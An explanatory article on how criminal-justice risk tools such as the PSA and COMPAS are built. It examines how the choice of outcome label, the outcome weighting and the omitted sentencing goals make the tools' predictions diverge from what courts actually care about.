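# How unclear policy goals and unrepresentative data distort the objectives of criminal-justice risk tools

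## What do criminal-justice risk tools predict, and how are they built?

A criminal-justice risk tool is a checklist, formula or machine-learning model that scores a person's chance of some future outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges and parole boards in the United States consult these scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, what sentence to impose, and when to release a prisoner. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, trace statistical models in criminal justice back to the 1920s. Part of the tools' appeal is that a fixed formula gives the same answer whichever judge uses it, whereas judges differ in their decisions. In New York City, Ludwig and Mullainathan report, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points above the strictest fifth.

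Two of the most prominent tools are the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The PSA, developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, is a free points system for pretrial decisions with public scoring rules. COMPAS is a commercial product that Northpointe, now Equivant, created in 1998. It has been at the centre of a dispute over racial fairness since *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that it was biased against Black defendants.

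### The three decisions

A judge makes the pretrial release decision within a day or two of arrest. The judge may release the defendant on a promise to return, set conditions such as location monitoring, require cash bail, or refuse release. Guilt is still undecided, so the court has no authority to punish. R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems*, a think tank's guide for policymakers, names the two purposes that can justify a restriction at this stage: getting the person back to court and, where the facts support it, protecting the public. Both concern future events, which makes pretrial release the most natural use for a predictive tool.

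A sentence depends on more than the defendant's likelihood of reoffending. Ludwig and Mullainathan also list the crime of conviction, the defendant's remorse and society's sense of just deserts. Virginia was the first state to write a risk tool into its sentencing guidelines, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*. The state wanted to open alternative sentences to the lowest-risk drug and property offenders. In 2017 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model laws, revised its Model Penal Code to direct state sentencing commissions to develop such tools. According to *Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia's judges use the state's tool, states have kept these tools advisory, so a judge may disregard the score.

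Parole boards decide when a prisoner with an indeterminate sentence, say four to seven years, goes free after serving the minimum. For *Parole in Perspective*, Wang (2025) read the statutes and manuals of the 35 states that have discretionary parole for many or most prison sentences. In 24 of them, the applicant must show a reasonable probability of staying within the law, or something very similar, so the board has to predict the applicant's conduct. But all 35 also require the board to weigh the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both. Guidelines for six boards include whether release would diminish the seriousness of the offence or undermine respect for the law, which a forecast of the applicant's conduct cannot determine.

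### How a tool is built

Suppose a county wants a tool for pretrial release. Its analysts need records of past defendants that show what a judge could have known at the time and what happened afterwards. Statisticians call the known facts, such as age 21 and one pending charge, *features* or inputs, and write them as *x*. The recorded outcome to predict is the *label*, *y*, which is 1 if police arrested the person again before trial and 0 if they did not. A training procedure uses the pairs of *x* and *y* to produce a rule that predicts *y* from a new person's *x*. As Ludwig and Mullainathan explain, the procedure also needs an *objective function*, which defines the exact penalty for each error. Under squared error, for example, the penalty for a forecast of 30 percent is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if police arrest the person and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 if they do not. The procedure selects the rule with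 the lowest total penalty.

The developers must first choose the outcome, and this is a value choice. The PSA has three, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, from the organisation that trains and supports the tool's users, defines as follows:

- *Failure to appear*: the person misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar.
- *New criminal arrest*: police arrest the person during pretrial release, whether they take the person into custody or issue a citation or summons.
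- *New violent criminal arrest*: the same, for a violent offence.

COMPAS is a family of scales, and the outcome predicted depends on the scale and the customer. New York's probation version predicts rearrest for any felony or misdemeanor within two years (Lansing, 2012, *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*). Michigan's violence scale predicts arrest for a violent felony within three years. The COMPAS pretrial scale uses a single score to predict both missed court dates and new felonies. One cannot determine from the data whether a citation for shoplifting belongs in the same category as an arrest for robbery, or whether two years is a better horizon than three.

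Next the developers gather cases, which determine whose past behaviour will represent everyone the tool later scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Northpointe built the COMPAS pretrial scale on a sample of 2,831 felony defendants, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

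The PSA's developers tested many of the hundreds of factors available and kept the nine that best predicted the three outcomes across jurisdictions, according to a companion sheet from Stanford Law School (2019). All nine come from the current case and the person's criminal history. The COMPAS pretrial scale also covers employment, housing stability, community ties and drug use. Data can show how well unemployment predicts an outcome, but whether it should count towards keeping someone in jail is a policy question.

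Once someone has chosen the label and the objective function, the next step, fitting the weights, is the most purely statistical one. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that the PSA's developers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded the results to whole numbers. Logistic regression expresses each input's effect as an odds ratio. If a person's chance of arrest is 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4. An input with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which is a 33 percent chance. Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum. Its violence scale, for instance, combines current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocational and educational problems, and history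 of noncompliance.

The PSA's arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, although its rules require users to automate it to avoid mistakes. Take a 21-year-old under arrest for a non-violent offence, with another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year. The points for a new criminal arrest, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), add up like this:

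| Input | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 |
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Failures to appear in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
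| Total | 13 | 7 |

The 21-year-old's seven points convert to a 5 on the PSA's scale of 1 to 6. A 23-year-old with the same record would have five points and score 4. A pending charge, though unproven, carries three times the points of a prior felony conviction. The other two outcomes have their own points tables. The 21-year-old scores 4 out of 6 for failure to appear and has two of a possible seven points for violence, below the four needed for the PSA's "violence flag".

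The fifth step is to convert the score into bands. A COMPAS report shows a score from 1 to 10 on each scale, under the headings low, medium and high. These scores are deciles, which rank people within a comparison group. A 10 places someone in the riskiest tenth of that group but doesn't give the probability of any outcome. Choosing where "high" begins is a value judgment, because it depends on how many people a court is willing to detain or supervise needlessly to prevent one more crime or missed hearing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also treat the cut-off as a normative matter.

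The last step is to attach recommendations to the score bands. The PSA does not recommend release or detention. Instead, each jurisdiction writes a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches scores to conditions. In an example from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a defendant who scores 1 for failure to appear and 2 for new arrest is released on their own promise, while one who scores 5 and 6 is supervised by pretrial services. The PSA's core requirements forbid users to merge its three scores into one (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022), so local officials decide how to weigh missed hearings against new arrests when they fill in the grid. By contrast, agencies used COMPAS for the placement, supervision and case management of offenders (Northpointe, 2011), and courts later used it in sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed this in 2016, provided that judges receive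 warnings about the tool's limits.

### How to read the numbers

An invented example illustrates the measures researchers use to judge a tool. A county releases 1,000 defendants, and police rearrest 200 of them before trial, so the *base rate* of rearrest is 20 percent.

The county calls someone high risk if their predicted chance of a new arrest is above a *threshold* of 30 percent. That flags 300 people, of whom police later arrest 120. The other 180 are false positives. Since 800 people had no new arrest, the *false positive rate* is 180 out of 800, or 22.5 percent. If the county is willing to accept more false positives to miss fewer people who will be arrested, it can lower the threshold to 15 percent without changing the model. It then flags 500 people, including 160 of the 200 who have a new arrest, but the false positive rate rises to 42.5 percent.

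*Calibration* is how closely predicted chances match observed frequencies. Among 100 people with a predicted 20 percent chance of a new arrest, about 20 should have one. In an illustration from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, people with a new-arrest score of 2 have a success rate of 85 percent. If a county relies on that figure, about 15 of every 100 such people it releases should have a new arrest. If 30 do, the tool is badly calibrated there.

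The *AUC*, or area under the curve, measures how well a tool ranks people by risk and needs no threshold. An AUC of 0.70 means that if one person who had a new arrest and one who did not are picked at random, the tool gives the first a higher score in 70 of 100 such pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Researchers prefer the AUC to accuracy, the share of correct predictions, because accuracy can be high for a rare event even when the tool fails to identify who will experience it. If 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a rule that predicts no one will reoffend is right 95 percent of the time but misses everyone who does.

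### What is in use in 2026

There is no full count of the jurisdictions that use risk tools. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026), in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, found that comprehensive data on the adoption of AI in the justice system was still limited. The available figures cover different stages and years. *Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026), a presentation on Hawaii's bail laws, counts 23 states besides Hawaii that use risk assessment for pretrial release. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, many counties elsewhere use it, and together they run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. In an older survey of 91 jurisdictions, the Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019), two in three counties reported using a pretrial tool, and half of the counties used it to set money bail. For parole, Wang found that most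 of the boards in the 35 states consult a risk tool at some point, though they often depart from it. Jails, prisons and probation departments also use such tools, mainly to plan programmes and supervision.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the risk tools in use around the world are mostly actuarial, meaning that they use conventional statistical formulas in which a researcher decides in advance how the inputs combine. They could identify only one real-world use of advanced machine learning, a system for Pennsylvania's parole board built on a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. They suggest that newer methods may offer little improvement, because machine learning does best with rich data such as images or text, while a risk tool typically uses a handful of facts about age, criminal record, charges and work. Simulations that compare the two approaches give mixed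 results. The opacity of the newer models may also discourage courts from using them.

A simple formula is easier to inspect, but it depends just as much on its label. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that ordinary linear regression is a form of machine learning in the sense that it also learns from pairs of *x* and *y*. If the label *y* is a poor measure of what the court wants to know, a nine-item checklist will have the same flaw as a random forest.

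### Three gaps between purpose and data

The outcome a tool predicts may not match the policy goal. Ludwig and Mullainathan observe that the outcomes given to algorithms often represent judges' goals poorly. A judge at a bail hearing may worry mainly about serious violence, but the PSA's new-arrest score counts a summons for a petty offence as a full failure. A sentencing judge must consider what punishment a person deserves as well as the risk they pose.

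Even when everyone agrees on the outcome to predict, records may also fail to capture it. If the aim is to prevent new crimes, the outcome is whether the person commits one. No one can observe this directly, so an arrest serves as a proxy, or recorded stand-in. Arrest records leave out offences that the police never trace to anyone and include arrests of people who did nothing. Records of missed court dates have the same weakness in a milder form, since the PSA's definition counts an absence only if the court reacts to it.

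Finally, the people in the records may differ from the people the tool scores. Defendants held in jail until trial cannot miss a hearing or commit a crime outside, so data on pretrial outcomes come only from defendants whom judges released. Populations also differ from place to place. By 2019, Northpointe was preparing to replace its pretrial scale in California with a new one, after a study of a Californian population.

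## What counts as crime when a tool predicts it?

A crime can be a breach of the criminal law, a harm someone does to other people, or an event the police record. A mugging that the victim reports and that ends in an arrest is all three. Other cases fit only one or two of these definitions, and whoever chooses a risk tool's label must decide whether to count them.

| Case | Breach of criminal law | Harm to others | Police record |
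|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of a small amount of an illegal drug | Yes | Little, directly | Only if police find the drug |
| An employer keeps back wages that workers have earned | In some places | Yes | Rarely |
| An assault that the victim never reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police arrest the wrong person | No | No | Yes |

Drug possession can dominate a tool's predictions even if nobody considers it the main danger. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) give the example of a defendant who is unlikely to commit a violent crime before trial but highly likely to be arrested again for something less serious, such as drug possession. A tool trained to predict arrests for any offense gives that defendant a high score.

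A worker may lose more to wage theft by an employer than a shop loses to a thief, but workers usually take the matter to a labour agency or a civil court. Because wage theft so rarely leads to an arrest, a model trained on arrests learns almost nothing about who will commit it.

Records leave out some crimes, such as the unreported assault, and how many they leave out is an empirical question for later. But even with a complete record of every breach of the law, a designer would still have to decide whether to include drug possession in the label, and whether to count it as much as an assault.

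### How five systems define the outcome

The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives Northpointe's definition, and *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) gives the PSA's. Scores from PATTERN, the US Bureau of Prisons' tool, affect which federal prisoners can receive earned time credits. According to the Department of Justice, PATTERN predicts general and violent recidivism in the three years after release. Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) turned the legal rules behind its label into a computer program. In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice publishes a measure of "proven reoffending". In the table below, a technical violation is a breach of release or supervision conditions, such as a missed appointment, without a new offence.

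| System | Event | Window | Technical violations | Who set the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS general scale | New misdemeanor or felony offence | Two years from the assessment | Not in the original label | The vendor |
| PSA | Separately: missed court date with a warrant; new arrest; new violent arrest | From release until the case ends | Not listed as an outcome | The philanthropy behind the tool |
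| PATTERN | Separately: any rearrest; violent rearrest | Three years from release | The previous federal tool counted those that led back to federal prison | The Justice Department and its contractors, under a statute |
| RisCanvi | Crime that leads back to prison | Five years from release | Not counted | Catalan authorities, through legal rules |
| England and Wales | Offence that ends in a conviction or caution | One year, plus six months for the case to finish | Not counted | The Ministry of Justice |

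Descriptions of PATTERN, the federal risk tool, use "recidivism" and related terms for several different outcomes. The First Step Act of 2018 ordered the attorney general to develop a system for assessing prisoners' risk of recidivism. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency that hired the developers, describes PATTERN as assessing the risk of "engaging in crime". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes recidivism under the Act as renewed contact with the justice system, "through arrest or otherwise". Prison Professors, an advice site for people facing prison, describes the outcome as any rearrest within three years. PATTERN's predecessor covered both rearrest and return to federal prison, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The First Step Act’s Risk and Needs Assessment Program*. Under these definitions, a burglar who is never caught has engaged in crime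 but has no rearrest. A former prisoner who goes back to prison for missing appointments has renewed contact with the system but may have committed no crime.

The definition of recidivism is similarly loose for COMPAS. Northpointe built the general scale to predict a new offence, but tested it against arrests, felony arrests, noncompliance and returns to prison, and used convictions in two Michigan studies. In a California sample of 6,485 people about to leave prison, its researchers examined returns for technical violations. Each one-point rise on the scale for vocational and educational problems was associated with an 11 percent higher rate of return. Northpointe cited this as evidence that its scales are predictive of recidivism, although a technical violation would not have met the original definition.

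Outsiders have also had to interpret the definition. *Machine Bias* relied on Northpointe's guide and, for most of its analysis, counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai stress that an offence and an arrest are different events. Their own article describes the COMPAS label inconsistently, since a footnote excludes misdemeanor arrests while the main text quotes the guide as including misdemeanors.

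In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo's program labels a person a recidivist if the earliest crime they committed after release and were convicted of took place within five years and led to prison. Singh and Castillo avoid rearrest labels because a court examines the evidence before a conviction, and because police arrest some groups at higher rates than others. The program uses the date of the crime because courts are slow, so some people finish one sentence and then return to prison for something they did before it began, which isn't recidivism.

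Applying such strict rules takes a lot of work. Staff used to do it by hand, but so irregularly that RisCanvi often lacked recent training data. Singh and Castillo used a program instead, and had specialists in sentence enforcement correct samples of its output until the program and the specialists agreed completely. They could then label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, of which 39 percent ended in recidivism. The outcomes for people who left prison in 2019 were not complete until 2024. The label counts preventive detention, so a person can be counted as a recidivist without a new conviction. It also leaves out anyone whose new crime brings only a fine. If judges began to replace short prison terms with fines, measured recidivism would fall even if behaviour stayed the same.

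The definition used in England and Wales falls between the two, because it counts a caution or a fine but not an arrest. Northpointe says the statistician John Copas, who developed a reconviction scale for England and Wales, strongly influenced its methods. Tools with similar statistical methods can therefore predict quite different outcomes.

A hypothetical man leaves prison, breaks his curfew in month 8 and is sent back for a few weeks. In month 20 police arrest him for shoplifting, but the prosecutor drops the case. In year 4 he commits a burglary and goes to prison for it. PATTERN's predecessor would have counted him as a recidivist from month 8. A label that counts any rearrest within three years would count him from month 20, as would the New York version of COMPAS that Lansing studied, if he was assessed at release. In England and Wales he has no proven reoffence, because the shoplifting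 and the burglary both came after the one-year window closed. In Catalonia he is a recidivist because of the burglary, and the shoplifting arrest is irrelevant.

The PSA's window closes when the case ends, so a defendant in a county with a long court backlog has more time to fail than one whose case ends in a month. The label therefore depends on the speed of the court as well as the defendant's conduct.

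### Missing court and fleeing

The PSA's definition of failure to appear covers both someone who moves abroad to escape trial and someone who misses court because their bus broke down, if the judge signs a warrant. The only exception is for defendants who turn out to have been in jail or prison on their court date.

A guide distributed by NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, calls this category "dated and overly broad". Most defendants attend their hearings, and those who miss one often do so by accident or for reasons beyond their control. According to the guide, courts that treat every absence as misconduct overestimate the risk and respond too harshly.

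Suppose that of 100 released defendants, 3 flee and 17 miss a hearing for other reasons. If the training data labels all 20 as failures to appear, 85 percent of those labels belong to people who did not flee. A model trained on these labels will put most weight on whatever predicts ordinary absences, perhaps an unstable address or no car, and may rate a well-organised defendant with money and a passport as low risk.

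A court may still want to predict ordinary absences, since they waste everyone's time and delay justice for victims. But ordinary absences and deliberate flight need different remedies. A text message or a lift to court can help someone who forgets dates or lacks transport, but neither will stop someone determined to escape. If one score covers both, the judge can see that something may go wrong but not which response would help.

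### What makes a crime violent

The definition of "violent crime" also varies. The *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* generally classes an offence as violent when a person causes or tries to cause physical injury. This includes robbery, kidnapping, domestic assault and conspiracy to commit any of these, but excludes threats and harassment. Each state then lists the offences in its own criminal code that qualify. State law can define violent crime differently for other purposes. New York, for instance, classes the burglary of a home as a violent felony even if the burglar meets nobody.

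The COMPAS violence scale predicts new "person offenses", whether misdemeanors or felonies. Michigan's version, described in the *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017), covers only felonies, so a misdemeanor assault counts only under the first definition.

Different kinds of violence also seem to have different predictors. Northpointe left the current offence out of its violence scale because including it did not help to predict violence in general. But the company considers the details of the current offence important for domestic and sexual assault, and recommends separate instruments for them. If Northpointe is right, a person can score as low risk on a general violence scale and still be dangerous to a partner.

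One practical reason developers stretch the category of violent crime, or predict any arrest instead, is that violent rearrests are fairly rare and a model needs many examples to learn from. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe this as a trade-off between how much data a designer has and how meaningful the data are. A designer who chooses the larger dataset can end up with a tool that more accurately predicts a less important outcome.

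### Two people, two rankings

Suppose a court has good estimates of two defendants' chances of rearrest. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each is rearrested at most once.

| | Nonviolent rearrest | Violent rearrest | Any rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46% | 4% | 50% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 25% |

A is twice as likely as B to be rearrested for any offense, but B is two and a half times as likely as A to be rearrested for a violent one. Both rankings are correct because they concern different outcomes, so more data would not reconcile them.

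One way to combine the outcomes is to give each a weight and add up the expected harm. If a violent offence counts 20 times as much as a nonviolent one, A's score is 0.46 + 20 × 0.04 = 1.26 and B's is 0.15 + 20 × 0.10 = 2.15, so B now ranks higher. The two tie when 0.46 + 0.04*w* = 0.15 + 0.10*w*, which gives a weight *w* of about 5.2. Anyone who thinks a violent offence is at least six times as bad as a nonviolent one should therefore be more worried about B, even if they disagree with the weight of 20.

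A tool that predicts only "any rearrest" in effect sets *w* to 1, a weight few people would defend if a designer asked them directly.

PATTERN gives each person a general score and a violence score, and the Bureau of Prisons uses whichever risk level is higher. It then sorts people into a lower group, who can receive earned time credits, and a higher group, who cannot. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that among 63,848 men in one validation sample, the violence score moved only 694 from the lower group to the higher one. Among 10,527 women, it moved 37. The general score alone would have produced the same grouping for nearly everyone. Someone like A, with a high chance of arrest for a nonviolent offense, can lose the credits however small the chance of violence.

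### Crime harm indices

Criminologists have proposed basing the weights for offences on sentencing. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which Lawrence Sherman and colleagues devised for England and Wales, weights each offence by the number of days in prison that sentencing guidelines set as the starting point for a first offender. The Office for National Statistics has a similar severity score based on the sentences that courts actually impose. Both mainly measure the harm from crime in an area, but a risk tool's label could use the same weights.

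The first argument for such an index is that a plain count also weights offences, by treating a stolen sandwich and a stabbing as equal. Sentencing guidelines are public, cover most offences and come from a body with legal authority. Using them to set the weights takes that decision away from a vendor's analysts. A detailed index also distinguishes between offences that the label "violent" groups together. If A's violent risk is all robbery, with a weight of 50, and B's is all minor assault, with a weight of 5, A's score becomes 2.46 and B's 0.65, so A again ranks higher.

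The main objection is that sentence lengths themselves reflect value judgments. A 1986 US federal law set the same five-year minimum sentence for dealing 5 grams of crack cocaine as for dealing 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the ratio stayed at 100 to 1 until Congress reduced it in 2010. An index built on those minimums would have treated crack as 100 times as harmful as powder, gram for gram. Sentences also reflect blame, not just harm. A failed murder attempt may hurt nobody and still bring a long sentence, while a careless driver who kills someone may receive a short one. Average sentences also depend on the criminal records of the people convicted. Guideline starting points for first offenders avoid that problem, but politics and tradition still shape them.

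High weights also magnify errors in small probabilities. If B's true chance of a violent rearrest is 5 percent rather than 10, B's score at a weight of 20 falls from 2.15 to 1.15, below A's 1.26. The rarer the offence, the harder its probability is to estimate, so the most serious crimes, which are rare, have the least reliable estimates as well as the largest weights.

These objections count against treating an index as a neutral measurement, but they don't justify returning to the plain count, whose weights are harder to defend and easier to overlook. A designer could try several sets of weights and report whose rank changes. If B outranks A under every set that anyone seriously proposes, disagreement about the exact values doesn't affect their order.

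### Three ways to understand a vague word

None of this settles whether a correct set of weights exists. Philosophers discuss a similar puzzle about when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) compares three philosophical accounts of such vagueness. The paper discusses the word "safety" in debates over AI systems, but "crime" raises the same difficulty, and the three accounts lead a designer to different choices.

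*Epistemicism* holds that the word has a sharp but unknown boundary. On this view, an exact number of grains makes a heap, and people who disagree about it either don't know the number or are talking about different things. If crime is like this, there is a fact about how many thefts are as bad as an assault, and the designer's job is to collect evidence about it. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with *preference learning*, which means inferring what people value from their choices. If judges consistently released people like A and detained people like B, one might infer that they give violence a weight above 5.2. But New York's judges differ so much in how often they release defendants that the analyst must first decide whose choices to trust. A judge's decision may also reflect a full jail or a weak case. Dobbe and colleagues add that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, and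 that collecting enough data on it can amount to surveillance.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai come close to this view. They accept that choosing to predict, and choosing an outcome and a measure of accuracy, are value judgments, but argue that once those choices are made, the gap between a tool's label and what it is meant to predict is a matter of fact. That is right if everyone agrees on the target. They take the target to be violent crime, but a legislature that also wants fewer burglaries has a different target, so the gap between the same label and that target will differ.

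*Semantic indeterminism* holds that a word's meaning is settled only as far as a community agrees on it. Romans and Persians could draw the line for a heap at different points without either being wrong. On this account, New York's use of rearrest and Catalonia's use of return to prison are two conventions with no hidden definition behind them. A designer should find out which convention applies, publish it, and revise the label when the tool is used in a new place, much as the PSA lets each state list its own violent offences. The drawback is that the same score can mean different things in two states. Dobbe and colleagues also object that this approach postpones the conflict without resolving it, because members of one community disagree too and someone still has to decide. They point to the EU's proposal for regulating AI, which left some of the precise technical solutions to the provider's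 discretion.

*Ontic incomparabilism* goes further and holds that no amount of knowledge would give a reason to prefer one boundary to another. Dobbe and colleagues connect it with value pluralism, the view that human values have no common scale. If safety and liberty cannot be measured against each other, a weight of 20 is not an estimate of anything, and the designer should keep the outcomes separate. The PSA's rule against merging its three scores fits this view. So does giving people the right to refuse a tool whose categories they reject, although Dobbe and colleagues consider it an open question whether refusal alone leads to anything fairer. Even with separate scores, a judge choosing between A and B for one place on a supervision programme still has to weigh theft against violence, or follow a local grid whose designers have already done so.

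Dobbe and colleagues do not adopt any of the three as it stands. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be *on a par*, meaning similar in importance, with neither better than the other, but not exactly equal. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) illustrate this with a choice between a banana and a doughnut for breakfast. Nutrition and taste have no common unit, but a person on a diet can still choose sensibly because the diet supplies a purpose. For a risk tool, this means stating what the score is for before choosing the label. A court deciding whom to detain to prevent injuries has good reason to rank B above A, while a probation office that wants to know how many of its clients will soon be back in court has good reason to rank A first. The people the tool affects should also have a way to object, and if they cannot agree, the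 developers should be free not to build it.

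## Do the tools predict what judges care about?

Even if a court has agreed on what counts as crime and has an accurate forecast of it for every defendant, a judge may have good reason to depart from the forecast's ranking, because judges consider more than risk. Economists call the value a decision-maker places on a consequence a *payoff*. *Omitted payoff bias* is the error of building or evaluating a tool by one predicted outcome when the decision-maker also cares about other things. The term comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of bail. Ludwig and Mullainathan also apply it to sentencing and parole.

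### How the rankings come apart

A simple model treats the judge's case for confining someone as a weighted sum:

*V* = *a* × risk + *b* × desert − *c* × harm of detention

Risk is the person's chance of committing a new crime. Desert is how much punishment they deserve, on a scale from 0 to 1; greater culpability raises it and remorse lowers it. The last term is the harm confinement would do to the person and anyone who depends on them. A tool that predicts only crime supplies only the first term, which in effect sets *b* and *c* to zero.

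In this example, two people are awaiting sentence. A 19-year-old went along with older friends who stole a car, and a 45-year-old planned a fraud against pensioners. For now, we ignore the harm of detention and give risk and desert a weight of 1 each.

| | Risk | Desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19-year-old | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 45-year-old | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The tool ranks the 19-year-old first and the judge ranks the 45-year-old first, even if both risk figures are right. If *b* is the weight a judge gives desert relative to risk, the two people tie when 0.6 + 0.2*b* = 0.3 + 0.7*b*, so *b* = 0.6. Any judge who gives desert more than 60 percent of the weight of risk will therefore rank them differently from the tool.

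Now suppose the 45-year-old is the only carer for two children. The judge puts the harm of detention at 0.4 for the 45-year-old and 0.1 for the 19-year-old, again with a weight of 1. The totals become 0.6 for the 45-year-old and 0.7 for the 19-year-old, so the 19-year-old now comes first. The judge's ranking matches the tool's, but only by coincidence, because the tool's ranking doesn't account for the children.

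If desert were unrelated to risk, leaving it out would misclassify individuals but wouldn't consistently disadvantage any group. The problem is worse when the two move in opposite directions, as they do with age. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long considered them less blameworthy because they are immature and impulsive. A tool that adds points for youth will tend to lead to harsher punishment of young people for the same conduct, which *Young and Dangerous*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes as inconsistent with centuries of legal doctrine.

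The same omission can distort an evaluation. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that even if a tool would lead to fewer arrests than judges do, with the same number of people in jail, it may do worse on something nobody measured. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked their simulated bail rule against several outcomes, including violent crime and racial disparities, but such checks are not yet standard.

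### Bail has fewer goals than sentencing

Omitted payoffs should matter less at a bail hearing, where the law directs the judge to consider a narrow set of risks. Ludwig and Mullainathan think this helps explain why so much research on algorithms concerns bail. But Kleinberg and colleagues note that a judge may also care about racial inequity, which a crime forecast leaves out.

At sentencing, a judge has four traditional purposes to consider, and a forecast of reconviction bears on them very unequally.

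| Purpose | What the judge needs to know | What a reconviction score adds |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution: giving the punishment a person deserves | How serious the crime was and how far the person is to blame | Nothing |
| Deterrence: discouraging crime through the threat of punishment | How this person and others respond to the threat | Very little |
| Incapacitation: preventing crime by confining the person | What the person would do if free | An estimate of the risk |
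| Rehabilitation: changing the person's behaviour | Which programme would work for this person | A sign of who may need help |

These purposes often conflict. A long sentence for the 19-year-old would prevent some crimes while it lasted, but it would exceed what they deserve and might deprive them of a job or an education. US federal law requires judges to consider just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public and the defendant's need for training or treatment. It doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two judges can both follow the statute and rank the same two people differently.

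Some legal theorists would reject the weighted sum altogether. Under the revised Model Penal Code, the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blameworthiness set a range of proportionate sentences, and the court may pursue goals such as incapacitation only within that range. Suppose the range is up to six months for the car theft and two to four years for the fraud. The 45-year-old then gets the longer sentence whatever the risk scores are, and no fixed value of *b* reproduces this rule for every possible risk.

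### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced its risk tool to save prison space. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders, so it aimed to divert 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a points system to predict a new felony conviction within three years, and launched it statewide in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Anyone under 30 gets 13 points for age, while five or more previous adult incarcerations add only nine. Offenders whose total falls below a cut-off are marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front sheet.

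Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just below the cut-off with people who scored just above it. The groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that officials had manipulated scores to move people across the line. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, although judges followed it in only 44 percent of the cases that had one.

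Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing how sentencing changed after the launch for eligible defendants and for defendants the tool did not cover. Neither incarceration nor the average sentence fell. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to sentence more harshly. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the highest fifth. Moving prison time towards riskier people should have reduced reoffending, but there was no robust evidence that it did.

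Leniency towards the young helps explain why. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones, whether or not the tool recommended diversion. The study's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that under-23s received sentences roughly a quarter shorter than those of older people with the same score.

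This leniency only partly shielded young defendants. After the launch, their chance of incarceration still rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase was 15 percentage points, and young defendants' sentences grew by around half relative to those of older defendants. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to punishing people according to what they deserve.

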